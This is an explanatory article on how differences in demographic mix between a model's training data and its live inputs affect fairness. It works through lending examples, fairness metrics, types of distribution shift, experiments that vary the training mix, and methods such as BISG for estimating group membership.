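# Demographic mismatch between training data and live inputs, and what it says about model bias

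## Training data, live inputs and the meaning of a biased outcome

A demographic mismatch exists when the people whose records a machine-learning model was trained on differ in sex, race, age or a similar characteristic from the people it is used on. For example, a lender might train a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan, using the records of past borrowers, eight in ten of them men. If all the new applicants are women, the model's predictions about them will be based on patterns learned mostly from men. The model will still return a prediction for every applicant, so the lender may see nothing wrong.

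The scenario resembles a demonstration by TrustyAI, an open-source toolkit for monitoring models. Two loan models had similar results for men and women on the training data but behaved very differently on the live inputs, the cases a model receives in use. Deciding whether the model treats women unfairly is harder than counting the women among the applicants, because "unfairly" has several exact definitions that can conflict, and because a change in who applies often brings other changes that a count cannot show.

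### Notation, shares and ratios

X stands for the features, the facts about an applicant that the model uses, such as income, number of children and length of employment. Y is the true outcome, which is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the model's prediction of Y, and in this example Ŷ = 1 also means that the lender grants the loan. A is the protected attribute, a characteristic on which law or policy forbids or restricts unequal treatment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses these four symbols; other papers use G, R or Z for A. Hardt and colleagues point out that leaving A out of the features gives little protection, because A can often be guessed well from other features.

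Let A = 1 for women and A = 0 for men. The group share π = P(A = 1) is the fraction of applicants who are women. In the lender's training data π is 0.2, and in its live inputs π is 1. The demographic mix of a body of data is the set of its group shares.

A share is easy to confuse with a ratio. In a group of 80 men and 20 women, the share of men is 80/100 = 0.8, while the ratio of men to women is 80/20 = 4. If the share of men rises to 0.9, the ratio rises to 9. A share always lies between 0 and 1, but a ratio has no upper limit and is undefined when the second group is empty. The demonstration for TrustyAI, a monitoring tool, reports a male/non-male "ratio" of about 0.8 in its training data, but the number is the average of a field that holds 1 for men and 0 for everyone else, so it is the share of men. A ratio of 0.8 would mean 80 men for every 100 women, or about 44 percent men.

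### Five measures on one small table

Here are 100 invented applicants, sorted by what the model decided and by what they would have done with the money.

| | Men (A = 0) | Women (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 42 | 7 |
| Would repay, refused | 18 | 3 |
| Would default, approved | 6 | 1 |
| Would default, refused | 14 | 9 |
| All applicants | 80 | 20 |

A real lender could not fill in the rows for refused applicants, because they never had a loan to repay. A group's base rate is the fraction of its members for whom the predicted outcome is actually true. In the full table, it is 60/80 = 0.75 for men and 10/20 = 0.50 for women.

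The two simplest measures are calculated from approval rates alone, without the true outcomes. The model approves 8 of 20 women (0.40) and 48 of 80 men (0.60). The statistical parity difference (SPD) is the favourable-prediction rate of the less favoured group minus that of the more favoured group, here 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. The disparate impact ratio (DIR) is the first rate divided by the second, here 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. An SPD of 0 or a DIR of 1 means that approval rates are equal, which is called demographic parity or statistical parity.

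Red Hat's *Monitoring model bias*, the documentation for a commercial platform that includes TrustyAI, counts an SPD between −0.1 and 0.1 as reasonably fair and gives 0.8 to 1.2 as example bounds for DIR. The values in the table fall outside both ranges. But one metric can be within its bounds while the other is not, even though SPD is the difference between the same two rates that DIR expresses as a ratio. A lender that approves 10 percent of men and 5 percent of women has an SPD of −0.05, which is within bounds, and a DIR of 0.5, which is not. If it approves 95 percent of men and 80 percent of women, the SPD of −0.15 is out of bounds and the DIR of 0.84 is within them.

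The sign of SPD also needs checking. Red Hat defines SPD as the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's, so a negative value means bias against the unprivileged group. But the sample output on the same page explains a negative value as a lower rate for men, who are the privileged group in the example. Recomputing one value by hand would show which group's rate a chart subtracts.

The other three measures also use Y. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. That chance is the true-positive rate, and it is 42/60 = 0.70 for men and 7/10 = 0.70 for women, so the model meets the condition. Equalized odds also requires the same false-positive rate, which is the chance of a loan among people who would default. The model fails this test because the rate is 6/20 = 0.30 for men and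 1/10 = 0.10 for women. A man who would default is therefore three times as likely to get a loan as a woman who would.

Predictive parity compares the fraction of approved applicants who repay, known as the positive predictive value, across groups. It is 42/48 = 0.875 for men and 7/8 = 0.875 for women. So on the same hundred people, the model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails equalized odds, SPD and DIR.

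No clever choice of model would have removed the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities within any group obey one equation, where p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR the true-positive and false-positive rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The equation gives a false-positive rate of 3 × 1/7 × 0.70 = 0.30 for men and 1 × 1/7 × 0.70 = 0.10 for women. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates p, their false-positive rates must differ unless prediction is perfect. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) concludes that a model can combine equal opportunity with predictive parity when base rates differ, but its false-positive rates will be unequal, and it advises practitioners to weigh that disparity first. A lender could also set a separate approval threshold for each group. *Data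 Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this can equalize error rates, but by the equation the predictive values will then differ.

The best-known dispute in the field concerned COMPAS, a score meant to help American courts estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both claims were correct. Because 51 percent of the black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants reoffended, any cutoff that gave predictive parity had to produce unequal error rates.

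"Biased" therefore means little until someone names the measure. Here it means only that there is a gap between groups on a stated measure. Whether a gap exists does not by itself show whether a model is fair. A perfect model, which approved everyone who would repay and no one else, would approve 75 percent of the lender's male applicants and 50 percent of its female applicants. Its SPD would be −0.25, a larger gap than the flawed model in the table produces. Conversely, Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can reach demographic parity by choosing male borrowers carefully and female borrowers at random.

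Measures that use Y avoid those two problems but don't account for what caused the recorded outcomes. If women repaid less often because earlier lenders gave them worse terms, the equal opportunity measure would not reveal this. All five measures depend only on Y, Ŷ and A, and Hardt and colleagues prove that no test based only on these variables can distinguish certain situations that people might judge quite differently. Chouldechova cautions that fairness is a social and ethical concept, "not a statistical one."

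### Four changes between training and use

Credit-risk work such as *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) still uses the vocabulary of a 2012 taxonomy by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, which separates changes in the features, in the outcomes and in the relation between the two. Fairness research has added a category that the taxonomy lacks, for changes in each group's share of the data.

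In a demographic shift, group shares, P(A), change while the distribution of features and outcomes within each group, P(X, Y | A), stays the same. Giguere and colleagues gave this definition in 2022 when they presented Shifty, an algorithm for training models that stay fair under such a shift. The lender would see a demographic shift if an advertisement doubled the number of women who apply, and the new women had the same incomes and repayment rates as the earlier ones.

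Under a pure demographic shift, the model still approves 40 percent of women and 60 percent of men, but the overall approval rate changes. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, write the overall rate as r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀). Here r₀ is the men's rate, r₁ is the women's rate and π is the share of applicants who are women. With the rates in the table, this is 0.60 − 0.20π, which gives 0.56 when a fifth of applicants are women and 0.40 when all are. The slope of this line is the SPD, which stays at −0.20 whatever the mix of applicants. A lender with no male applicants left would have to take the men's rate from older cases to calculate it.

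*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) and a later survey, *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), use the term more loosely, counting any change in P(A) as a demographic shift. Under that definition, the approval rate within each group may also change, and the calculation above no longer holds.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of features, P(X), while the chance of repayment at given features, P(Y | X), stays the same. A recession that lowers applicants' incomes is an example, provided that people at any given income repay as reliably as before. *Fairness Transferability* (2022) describes a less obvious cause, in which would-be borrowers react to the lender's own policy by changing their features or not applying. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, lists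 "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, though readers could easily take that name to mean a change in group shares.

A base rate can also change within one group. If layoffs hit a trade that employs mostly women, fewer women repay while men's repayment rate stays the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies this kind of change when the distribution of features among repayers and among defaulters in each group, P(X | Y, A), stays constant. It proves that some fairness criteria then stay fixed while others change.

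The table shows what happens when the women's base rate falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and the model stays the same. The model still approves 70 percent of the women who would repay and 10 percent of those who would default, so equal opportunity holds and the gap in false-positive rates is unchanged. But the women's approval rate drops from 0.40 to 0.25, which moves the SPD from −0.20 to −0.35. Their positive predictive value falls from 0.875 to 0.70, and predictive parity no longer holds.

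Finally, in concept shift, the relationship between the features and the outcome, P(Y | X), changes. For example, ten years with one employer used to be a good sign of repayment, but after a wave of plant closures it is a much weaker one. Concept shift and covariate shift can each affect only one group, and either change within a group is a within-group shift. A change in a group's base rate always involves at least one of them, because the group's features and how they relate to repayment together determine the base rate.

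The four changes are distinct in theory, but they can be hard to tell apart in figures that pool men and women. In the table, the overall repayment rate falls from 0.70 to 0.50 as the share of women rises from 0.2 to 1. An analyst who looked only at the overall rate might conclude that borrowers had become less reliable, even though neither group had changed. Similarly, if a model does not use A, and women and men with the same features repay at different rates, a new mix of women and men changes P(Y | X) for the whole pool, so a demographic shift looks like a concept shift.

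Someone at the lender who says "the demographics changed" may mean any of the four changes, or several together. Barrainkua and colleagues judge that most real shifts are compound. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, tested two medical applications and found cases more complex than the literature often assumes. Taturyan and colleagues call changes in group shares "the primary driver of deployment bias in practice", which may hold in some settings, but there is little reason to expect shifts in lending to be that simple. A bank that opens branches in a new region may find that more of its applicants are women, that they earn less than the women it lent to before, that fewer of them repay, and that owning a house predicts repayment less well there. A count of men and women would detect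 only the change in group shares.

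## How a different demographic mix leads to unfair outcomes

A fixed lending model applies the same rule to every applicant, so it does not treat a woman differently because more women have started to apply. When outcomes become less fair after the mix changes, the cause is often a weakness the model had from the start that now affects more people. The lender needs to find the source of the weakness, because retraining on recent applicants fixes some problems but only moves others to a different group.

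### Training for the lowest average error

Most training procedures are designed to minimize a model's average error on the training data. Each record counts equally, so a group with few records has little influence on the result.

Suppose that a model can predict only one number for everyone. The right number is 50 for group A and 40 for group B, and training minimises the average squared error. If B's share of the training data is b, the average squared error of a prediction c is

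(1 − b)(c − 50)² + b(c − 40)²

This is smallest at c = 50 − 10b. When B makes up 10 percent of the training data, the model predicts 49, which is off by 1 for A and by 9 for B.

If B grows from 10 to 60 percent of the live inputs, the average distance from the right number rises from 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 9 = 5.8. But the model still predicts 49, and neither group's error changes.

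| Share of B in training | Prediction | Error for A | Error for B | Average error, 10% B live | Average error, 60% B live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 45 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 44 | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

Retraining on the live mix gives a prediction of 44. The average error falls to 4.8, but A's error rises from 1 to 6 while B's falls from 9 to 4. The two errors add up to 10 in every row, so changing the training mix can only shift error from one group to the other. To reduce both errors, the model needs a feature that distinguishes A from B. It could then predict 50 for A and 40 for B, whatever their shares.

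The harm to B in this example comes from the training mix, together with a model too simple to fit both groups. If B makes up 10 percent of both the training data and the live inputs, there is no mismatch, but B's error is still 9. The change in the live mix only increases the number of people affected.

Real models use features, so a lender's records of men also teach the model something about women, such as how income relates to repayment. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how much each kind of record helps:

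error of group g ≈ σ²/(n_g)^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group, n is the total number from all groups, and the other symbols are constants estimated from data. Only the group's own records reduce the first term, while any record reduces the second. The last term, δ, is error that more data cannot remove. The formula depends on the number of records from the group as well as on the group's share of the data. A lender with 20 percent women among 100 borrowers knows much less about women than one with 20 percent among 100,000.

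Under Rolf and colleagues' formula, a small group can need more than its population share of the training data, even though it contributes little to the average error. If groups differ only in size and p = 1, average error for the whole population is lowest when training shares are proportional to the square roots of the population shares. A group that makes up 10 percent of the population should then supply 25 percent of the training data, because its first few records reduce error more than the majority's last few.

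### A group missing from the training data

If the training data contain no women, the model has to extrapolate from men. That may work well if the same features predict repayment in the same way for both sexes. But suppose that men with gaps in their employment often default, while most women with such gaps took time off for children and repay as reliably as anyone else. A model trained on men would reject many of these women, and the lender could not discover the mistake from its training data. The harm comes from the difference between the training data and the applicants, since leaving women out of the training data would harm nobody if no women applied.

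In *Frequency Matters* (2025), Huber, Boutros and Damer deliberately produced this kind of failure in face recognition, where a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. They trained one model on 1.2 million photographs split about equally among four ethnic groups, and four more models that each left out a different group. On pairs of African faces, the full model was right 92.92 percent of the time and the model trained without African faces 80.25 percent, so the error rate nearly tripled. Leaving out a group also cut the training data by a quarter, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

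Leaving a group out of the training data can increase the error for that group without widening the gap between groups. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) trained a system to find faces in photographs, leaving out either women's or men's faces. Leaving out women's faces made the system worse at detecting women but narrowed the gap between the sexes, while leaving out men's faces widened it. Both results would make sense if women's faces were already easier to detect. An analyst who looked only at the gap would have counted the worse detection of women as an improvement.

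Other studies found that models extrapolated better than their training data might suggest. *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026) trained models on recordings from one sex and tested them on both. Performance was lower overall than with mixed training data, but the differences were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence either way, because each single-sex training set also had half as much data.

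Training data and live inputs can share a group label and still match poorly. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) describes models trained to outline brain structures using scans from a single group, such as white women. For one structure, a model trained on white women got its best results on black women. Models trained on black subjects did worse than models trained on white subjects. Someone who knew only which groups were missing from the training data could not have predicted these results.

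### One threshold for everyone

Many models return a score, and the lender approves everyone who scores above a threshold. Developers often adjust the scores using a calibration set, which is data they use to compare predicted chances with actual outcomes. If they pool men and women in that set, the adjustment mostly suits whichever group has more records.

Suppose 66 percent of the men and 86 percent of the women with a certain score repay. If women make up 20 percent of the people with that score in the calibration set, the pooled repayment rate is 0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 86 = 70 percent. The lender therefore treats the score as a 70 percent chance of repayment, which is 4 percentage points too high for men and 16 too low for women. If the lender requires a 75 percent chance, it refuses all these women, even though 86 percent of them would repay.

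Recalibrating on live inputs can cause the opposite mistake. When women make up 80 percent of applicants at that score, the pooled repayment rate is 82 percent. The lender then approves everyone with that score, including the men, whose chance of repayment is still 66 percent.

The harm comes from the demographic mix of the calibration set, which may differ from that of both the training data and the live inputs. A lender could buy a model trained on a balanced national sample and then calibrate it on its own mostly male customers. Comparing the demographic mix of the training data with that of the live inputs would not reveal the problem.

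Changing the threshold shared by all groups can also change the gaps between them a lot, even when the model and the population stay the same. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) gives an example from Adult, a dataset of US census records often used to predict who earns more than $50,000. It compares the usual threshold of 0.5 with one of about 0.22, chosen on pooled validation data to balance two kinds of error. At the lower threshold, the gap in favourable predictions between groups grew from 0.24 to 0.40, but a gap based on error rates shrank from 0.39 to 0.28. Accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.78. Anyone comparing a model's gaps before and after deployment should first check that the threshold is the same.

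### A gap on an attribute whose shares have not changed

A change in the share of women among applicants can create a gap in approval rates between races. Suppose a model approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women among applicants of race 1, and 50 percent of both among applicants of race 2. If women make up a share w of the applicants of each race, the approval rate is 0.6 − 0.2w for race 1 and always 0.5 for race 2, so the two rates are equal only when half the applicants are women.

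When half the applicants are women, both races have an approval rate of 0.5. When 80 percent are women, the rate for race 1 falls to 0.44, which leaves a race gap of 0.06. With 20 percent women, the gap would be the same size but in favour of race 1.

The live mix caused this gap, but only because the model already approved men and women of race 1 at different rates. The shares of the two races may have stayed the same, so a lender that counts only race would see a gap appear with no apparent cause. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) proves that a fixed model's gap cannot change unless the makeup of at least one group changes. Here the makeup of both races changed, from half women to mostly women.

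To find the source, the lender would have to calculate approval rates for each combination of race and sex. This soon becomes difficult with more attributes. Two sexes, four races and six age groups make 48 combinations, and some may contain only a few applicants.

### Experiments that changed the training mix

These examples show what can happen, but not how much the training mix matters in practice. To measure that, researchers have trained the same kind of model many times, varying the groups' shares of the training data.

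Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases from X-rays. X-rays of women made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the training images. The total number of images and the number of cases of each disease for each sex stayed the same, so neither could explain a difference in results. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits.

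The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. When one sex made up only 25% of the training images, average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with equal shares. But models trained entirely on one sex did not do significantly better on that sex than models trained on both equally. Equal shares therefore helped the smaller group without measurably lowering AUC for the larger one. They saw the same tendency in a second collection of X-rays and with two other network designs.

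Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of groups in five datasets, again keeping the amount of training data constant. In a set of animal and vehicle photographs, average loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10 percent or more than 80 percent of the training data. In a set of skin images, it rose when less than 20 percent came from patients aged 55 or over. Between these extremes, average loss hardly changed, although the losses of individual groups could still vary considerably. Average loss depended less on the mix in the other three datasets, which covered book reviews, online courses and incomes.

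An equal mix was not always best, and the best mix was hard to estimate in advance. Rolf and colleagues tried to predict it for book reviews from pilot samples of 5,000. For a new training set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of history books ranged from almost zero to 82 percent, depending on the pilot sample. Their formula describes general trends well enough, but developers should be wary of using it to set an exact target.

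More recent work shows that underrepresentation can affect one sex more than the other. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained models to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, using seven sex ratios from all men to all women. They kept the ages and the proportion of malignant lesions equal across the sets and tested every model on equal numbers of men and women. Their standard model did better on men when men made up 75 percent or more of the training data. It did about equally well on both sexes when women made up 50, 75 or 95 percent, and it did better on women only when the training data included no men.

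So a 95/5 split produced a gap in one direction but not the other. The researchers ran only five repetitions per ratio and chose not to test for significance, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that equally large mismatches do equal harm.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to explain why studies of this kind disagree. They trained models on random samples of chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They then retrained each model's last layer repeatedly, raising one group's share of the data from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. For some groups, the share made no difference. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether the retraining data had no older patients or only older patients. But the skin model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source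 when the retraining data had no images from that source.

Alloula and colleagues found no consistent relation between how much a group benefited and either how few records it had in the original data or how poorly the original model performed on it. A better predictor was how differently the model represented two groups internally. Before a neural network makes its final decision, it turns each input into a list of numbers. If the lists for men and women with the same diagnosis look alike, the last layer can learn almost everything it needs for women from men's records.

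The researchers turned this idea into a theorem. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two groups' lists, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any event that depends on the list. It is 0 if the lists have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The researchers compare people with the same true outcome, and they require that the distance be at most ε for each outcome. If two models differ only in the mix used to train the last layer, then

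change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

With ε = 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, a new mix can change a group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The theorem does not imply that a large ε leads to a large change. In the experiments, however, groups that were further apart tended to be more sensitive to the mix.

The same team also adapted two large, ready-made radiology models. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by type of procedure or by the angle of the X-ray raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. The small effect of sex and race does not necessarily contradict Larrazabal and colleagues, who also worked with chest X-rays, because in most of the experiments by Alloula and colleagues, the model had already learned from a broad mix of people before the team changed the proportions. When they trained models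 from scratch, the effect of the mix was up to ten times as large. The warning from Larrazabal and colleagues is therefore more relevant to developers who train a new model on their own records than to those who make small adjustments to an existing one.

Training on equal shares of each group sometimes gives no advantage. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025) trained four models to estimate heart rate from an optical pulse sensor, using training data with 20, 50 or 80 percent women. It tested each model on six pairings of training and test data, for 24 comparisons. The 50 percent mix gave the lowest error in 5 of them and the smallest gap between the sexes in 7. A mix picked at random from the three would be best on either measure about 8 times. Which sex had the larger errors depended mainly on the test data. On one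 dataset, every model had larger errors for women at every training mix, while on two others women's errors were generally smaller.

Balancing the training data clearly helped in another study, *FairTalking-Bench*. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained each detector of deepfakes (AI-generated videos of people) once on a balanced set and once on an imbalanced set of the same size, then tested both versions on balanced data. For one detector, balance reduced a measure of unequal false-positive rates from 49.38 to 27.33 percent and raised the AUC from 98.97 to 99.92 percent. Balance also helped in most other comparisons. But much of the disparity remained, and its exact size is uncertain because the test set has only about 300 real videos to cover 48 combinations of sex, race and age.

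*SynthFaces* (2026) reports that a face-recognition model trained on a demographically balanced set of artificial faces had a smaller gap in error rates between racial groups than a model trained on another set, Vec2Face. The ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest, which would be 1 if the groups were equal, averaged 1.097 over five tests for the first model and 1.531 for the second. The first model was less accurate overall, however. The two training sets also differed in more than their demographic mix, so balance may not fully explain the smaller gap.

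### Why balanced data can leave a gap

Balancing the training data changes how many records each group has but does not correct errors in those records. If a lender has wrongly marked reliable women as defaulters, more records made in the same way will contain more of the same mistakes.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared underrepresentation with label bias in five tables of personal data and two collections of medical images. In some training sets they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they kept the group but changed some of its favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, a form of label bias. They left the test data unchanged so that they could measure the damage against the original outcomes.

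Removing people did less harm than much of the fairness literature suggests, and wrong labels did more. Wrong labels could be especially harmful when combined with proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group. The most extreme experiments reversed every favourable outcome in a group, which is far more error than most real records are likely to contain. The size of the difference may therefore not be the same for a lender with a few mistaken entries, but the result shows that a model can be badly biased even when no women are missing from its training data.

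Proxies let the model learn a separate rule for the mislabelled group. In the example of groups A and B, suppose the records put B at 36 when the right number is 40. A model that can distinguish the groups will predict 36 for B, however many B records the developer adds. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a supporting experiment in which researchers mislabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one group of each medical dataset. Correct examples from the other group mostly made up for the mistakes when a model could not easily tell the groups apart, but accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further when it could.

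Even when the labels are correct, one group's outcomes may be harder to predict from the available features. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) measured this in US census data on full-time workers. For each of 400 combinations of states, groups and features, it calculated how much the best model for each group improved on a simple baseline, then divided one group's improvement by the other's. A ratio of 1 means that the features help both groups equally. The ratios ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. In North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for those of white workers, and collecting more records of white workers would not make their age more informative.

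Differences between age groups in skin diagnosis may have a similar cause. Raumanns and colleagues trained models on mostly younger patients, on equal shares of five age groups, and on mostly older patients. The models did best on the younger groups every time. The training set of mostly older patients was about half as large as the other two, so it was not an ideal test of whether more data from older people would help. But the models trained on equal shares also showed the gap, which a shortage of older patients cannot explain in their case.

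Sex can matter in the same way. Klingenberg and colleagues (2023) found that MRI-based detection of Alzheimer's disease performed better for women than for men (*Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*). Raumanns and colleagues point out that the training data had equal numbers of both sexes, and they see the result as evidence that physical differences between men and women can produce a performance gap without any imbalance in the data.

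A limited sample can hurt one group more than another even when both groups supply the same number of records. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) explains how this happens when two groups share a model. Any finite sample gives slightly wrong estimates, and the same wrong estimate can produce larger errors for one group if the groups' features differ. For instance, if a model gives slightly too much weight to income, its predictions will be close for applicants near the average income and further off for those with very high or very low incomes. A group with more people at the extremes will have larger errors, even if it supplied half the records.

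Developers can also balance training data on the wrong attribute. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) notes that equal numbers of people or images from each group do not seem to make face recognition equally accurate across groups, and examines the brightness of the face in the photograph instead. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that a few ethnic categories may be too crude a basis for balancing. Two datasets with the same number of people labelled Asian can still contain very different faces.

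Some of the most misleading patterns in a dataset may be unrelated to demographics. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration for finding such patterns before training. In a set of medical images, image height, width and year posed the highest risk of causing bias. In a set of health records, clinical specialty posed a higher risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

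The article also gives an example of how this happens, in which a developer combines images from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The cancer images may often include a ruler, because doctors use one to track tumour growth. A model can then learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer and fail on phone photographs, which have none. Selecting equal numbers of men and women from each clinic would not solve this, because the cancer images would still often include rulers.

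## Getting the group data and choosing what to compare it with

To check whether the share of women among its applicants differs from the share in its training data, a lender needs to know the sex of the people in both. Many lenders never recorded it. Those that did must also choose a baseline, which is the data they compare the live group shares with. The training data is the obvious baseline, but other data is sometimes more suitable.

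Users of monitoring software have to decide for themselves how to get the group data and what to compare it with. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) describes a system that tracks a model's predictions and alerts the model's developers when the predictions for one group move away from those for another. The developers first have to define the groups, name the fields that encode them and supply statistics for each group from the training data, and the system will still produce figures if a field is wrong.

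### Where the protected attribute comes from

A demographic attribute such as sex is easiest to get when the model uses it as an input. In TrustyAI's demonstration, sex was an input, so every live case included it. But many countries forbid lenders from basing credit decisions on sex or race, and when a model doesn't use an attribute, its live inputs don't include it.

A lender can instead ask applicants on a separate, voluntary form and keep the answers away from the model and the staff who decide on loans. The form and the loan decision need a shared application number so that they can be linked later. The lender should set this up before it starts using the model, since people it has already refused are unlikely to answer a questionnaire.

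Some applicants will leave the form blank. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them women, and 70 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women answer. The lender receives 560 answers from men and 100 from women, so women appear to make up 15 percent of applicants instead of 20. If the lender later makes the form friendlier and 90 percent of the women answer, their apparent share rises to 24 percent, although the true share is still 20.

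The lender does not know these response rates, but it can calculate limits on women's true share. In the first period, 340 people did not answer. Women's share is 10 percent if all 340 were men and 44 percent if all were women. In the second period, the limits are 18 and 44 percent. The two ranges overlap so much that the lender cannot tell whether women's share changed.

Blanks distort the data more when software fills them in. If a field holds 1 for women and 0 for everyone else, and the system stores a blank as 0, 340 people of unknown sex are counted as men and the share of women falls to 10 percent. Keeping "no answer" as a separate category, and tracking its share too, is safer.

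A change in how groups are coded can also look like a change in the population. In 2024 the US government added a category to its race and ethnicity standards for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, whom agencies previously counted as white. A lender that adopts the new categories will probably see its share of white applicants fall even if the same people keep applying. The lender can merge categories until the old and new records match, which loses the new detail, or ask a sample of applicants both versions of the question and see how the answers correspond. A cruder error occurs when one system stores women as 1 and its replacement stores them as 0, so that a recorded share of 0.2 becomes 0.8.

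### Inferring race from a surname and an address

When no record of race exists, American analysts often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Researchers at the RAND Corporation published the method in 2009 for health plans, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later used it to look for discrimination in car loans.

BISG starts with the surname. The US Census Bureau publishes a list of common surnames with the percentage of people of each race who have them, and these percentages give a first estimate. The analyst then finds the small census area that contains the applicant's address and looks up what fraction of each racial group's national population lives there. Multiplying the two figures for each race, and dividing by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1, gives the final probabilities:

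P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / sum of the same product over all races

Here is the calculation for an invented applicant, with only two races to keep it short.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Members of the group who live in this area, per 100,000 nationally | 1 | 8 |
| Product | 0.70 | 2.40 |
| Final probability | 0.23 | 0.77 |

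Based on the surname alone, the applicant was probably white, but adding the address made that unlikely. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. That is only roughly true, because families and immigrant communities cluster.

A common mistake is to multiply by the neighbourhood's racial makeup instead of the figures in the second row. If the country has five times as many white as black people, this area has 8 black residents for every 5 white ones, so it is 62 percent black. Using 0.38 and 0.62 in place of 1 and 8 would give a probability of only 0.41 that the applicant is black. This is too low because the surname percentages already reflect the larger number of white people, and the neighbourhood percentages count it again.

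To estimate a group's share, the analyst should average the probabilities rather than assign each person to their most likely race. If 100 applicants each have a 0.3 probability of being black and a higher probability of being another race, averaging gives an estimated black share of 30%, while assigning each applicant to their most likely race gives 0%.

Even the average can miss the change the lender is looking for. BISG probabilities describe everyone with a certain surname and address, and the people who apply for a loan may be a different mix. Suppose that every applicant's surname and address give a 0.3 probability of being black and 0.7 of being white, and that black residents begin to apply at twice the rate of white residents. The true black share of applicants becomes 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7) = 0.46, but the estimate stays at 0.30 because the surnames and addresses look the same as before.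 BISG can detect a change in applicants' neighbourhoods or surnames, but not a change in who applies within those groups.

### Correcting a share for wrong labels

BISG does not estimate sex, but a lender can guess it from first names. Two numbers describe how good the guesses are. Sensitivity is the chance that the method labels a woman as a woman, and specificity is the chance that it labels a man as a man. If π is the true share of women, then

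observed share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, a true share of 0.20 appears as 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21, and a true share of 0.50 appears as 0.425 + 0.025 = 0.45. The two kinds of mistake cancel at a true share of 0.25. The method overstates smaller shares and understates larger ones. It also understates changes, so when women's share rose by 30 percentage points, the lender saw a rise of only 24.

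Solving the equation for π gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed share of 0.45 gives 0.40/0.80 = 0.50, which is the correct value. With more than two groups, the same calculation requires a table of how often the method misclassifies each group as each of the others.

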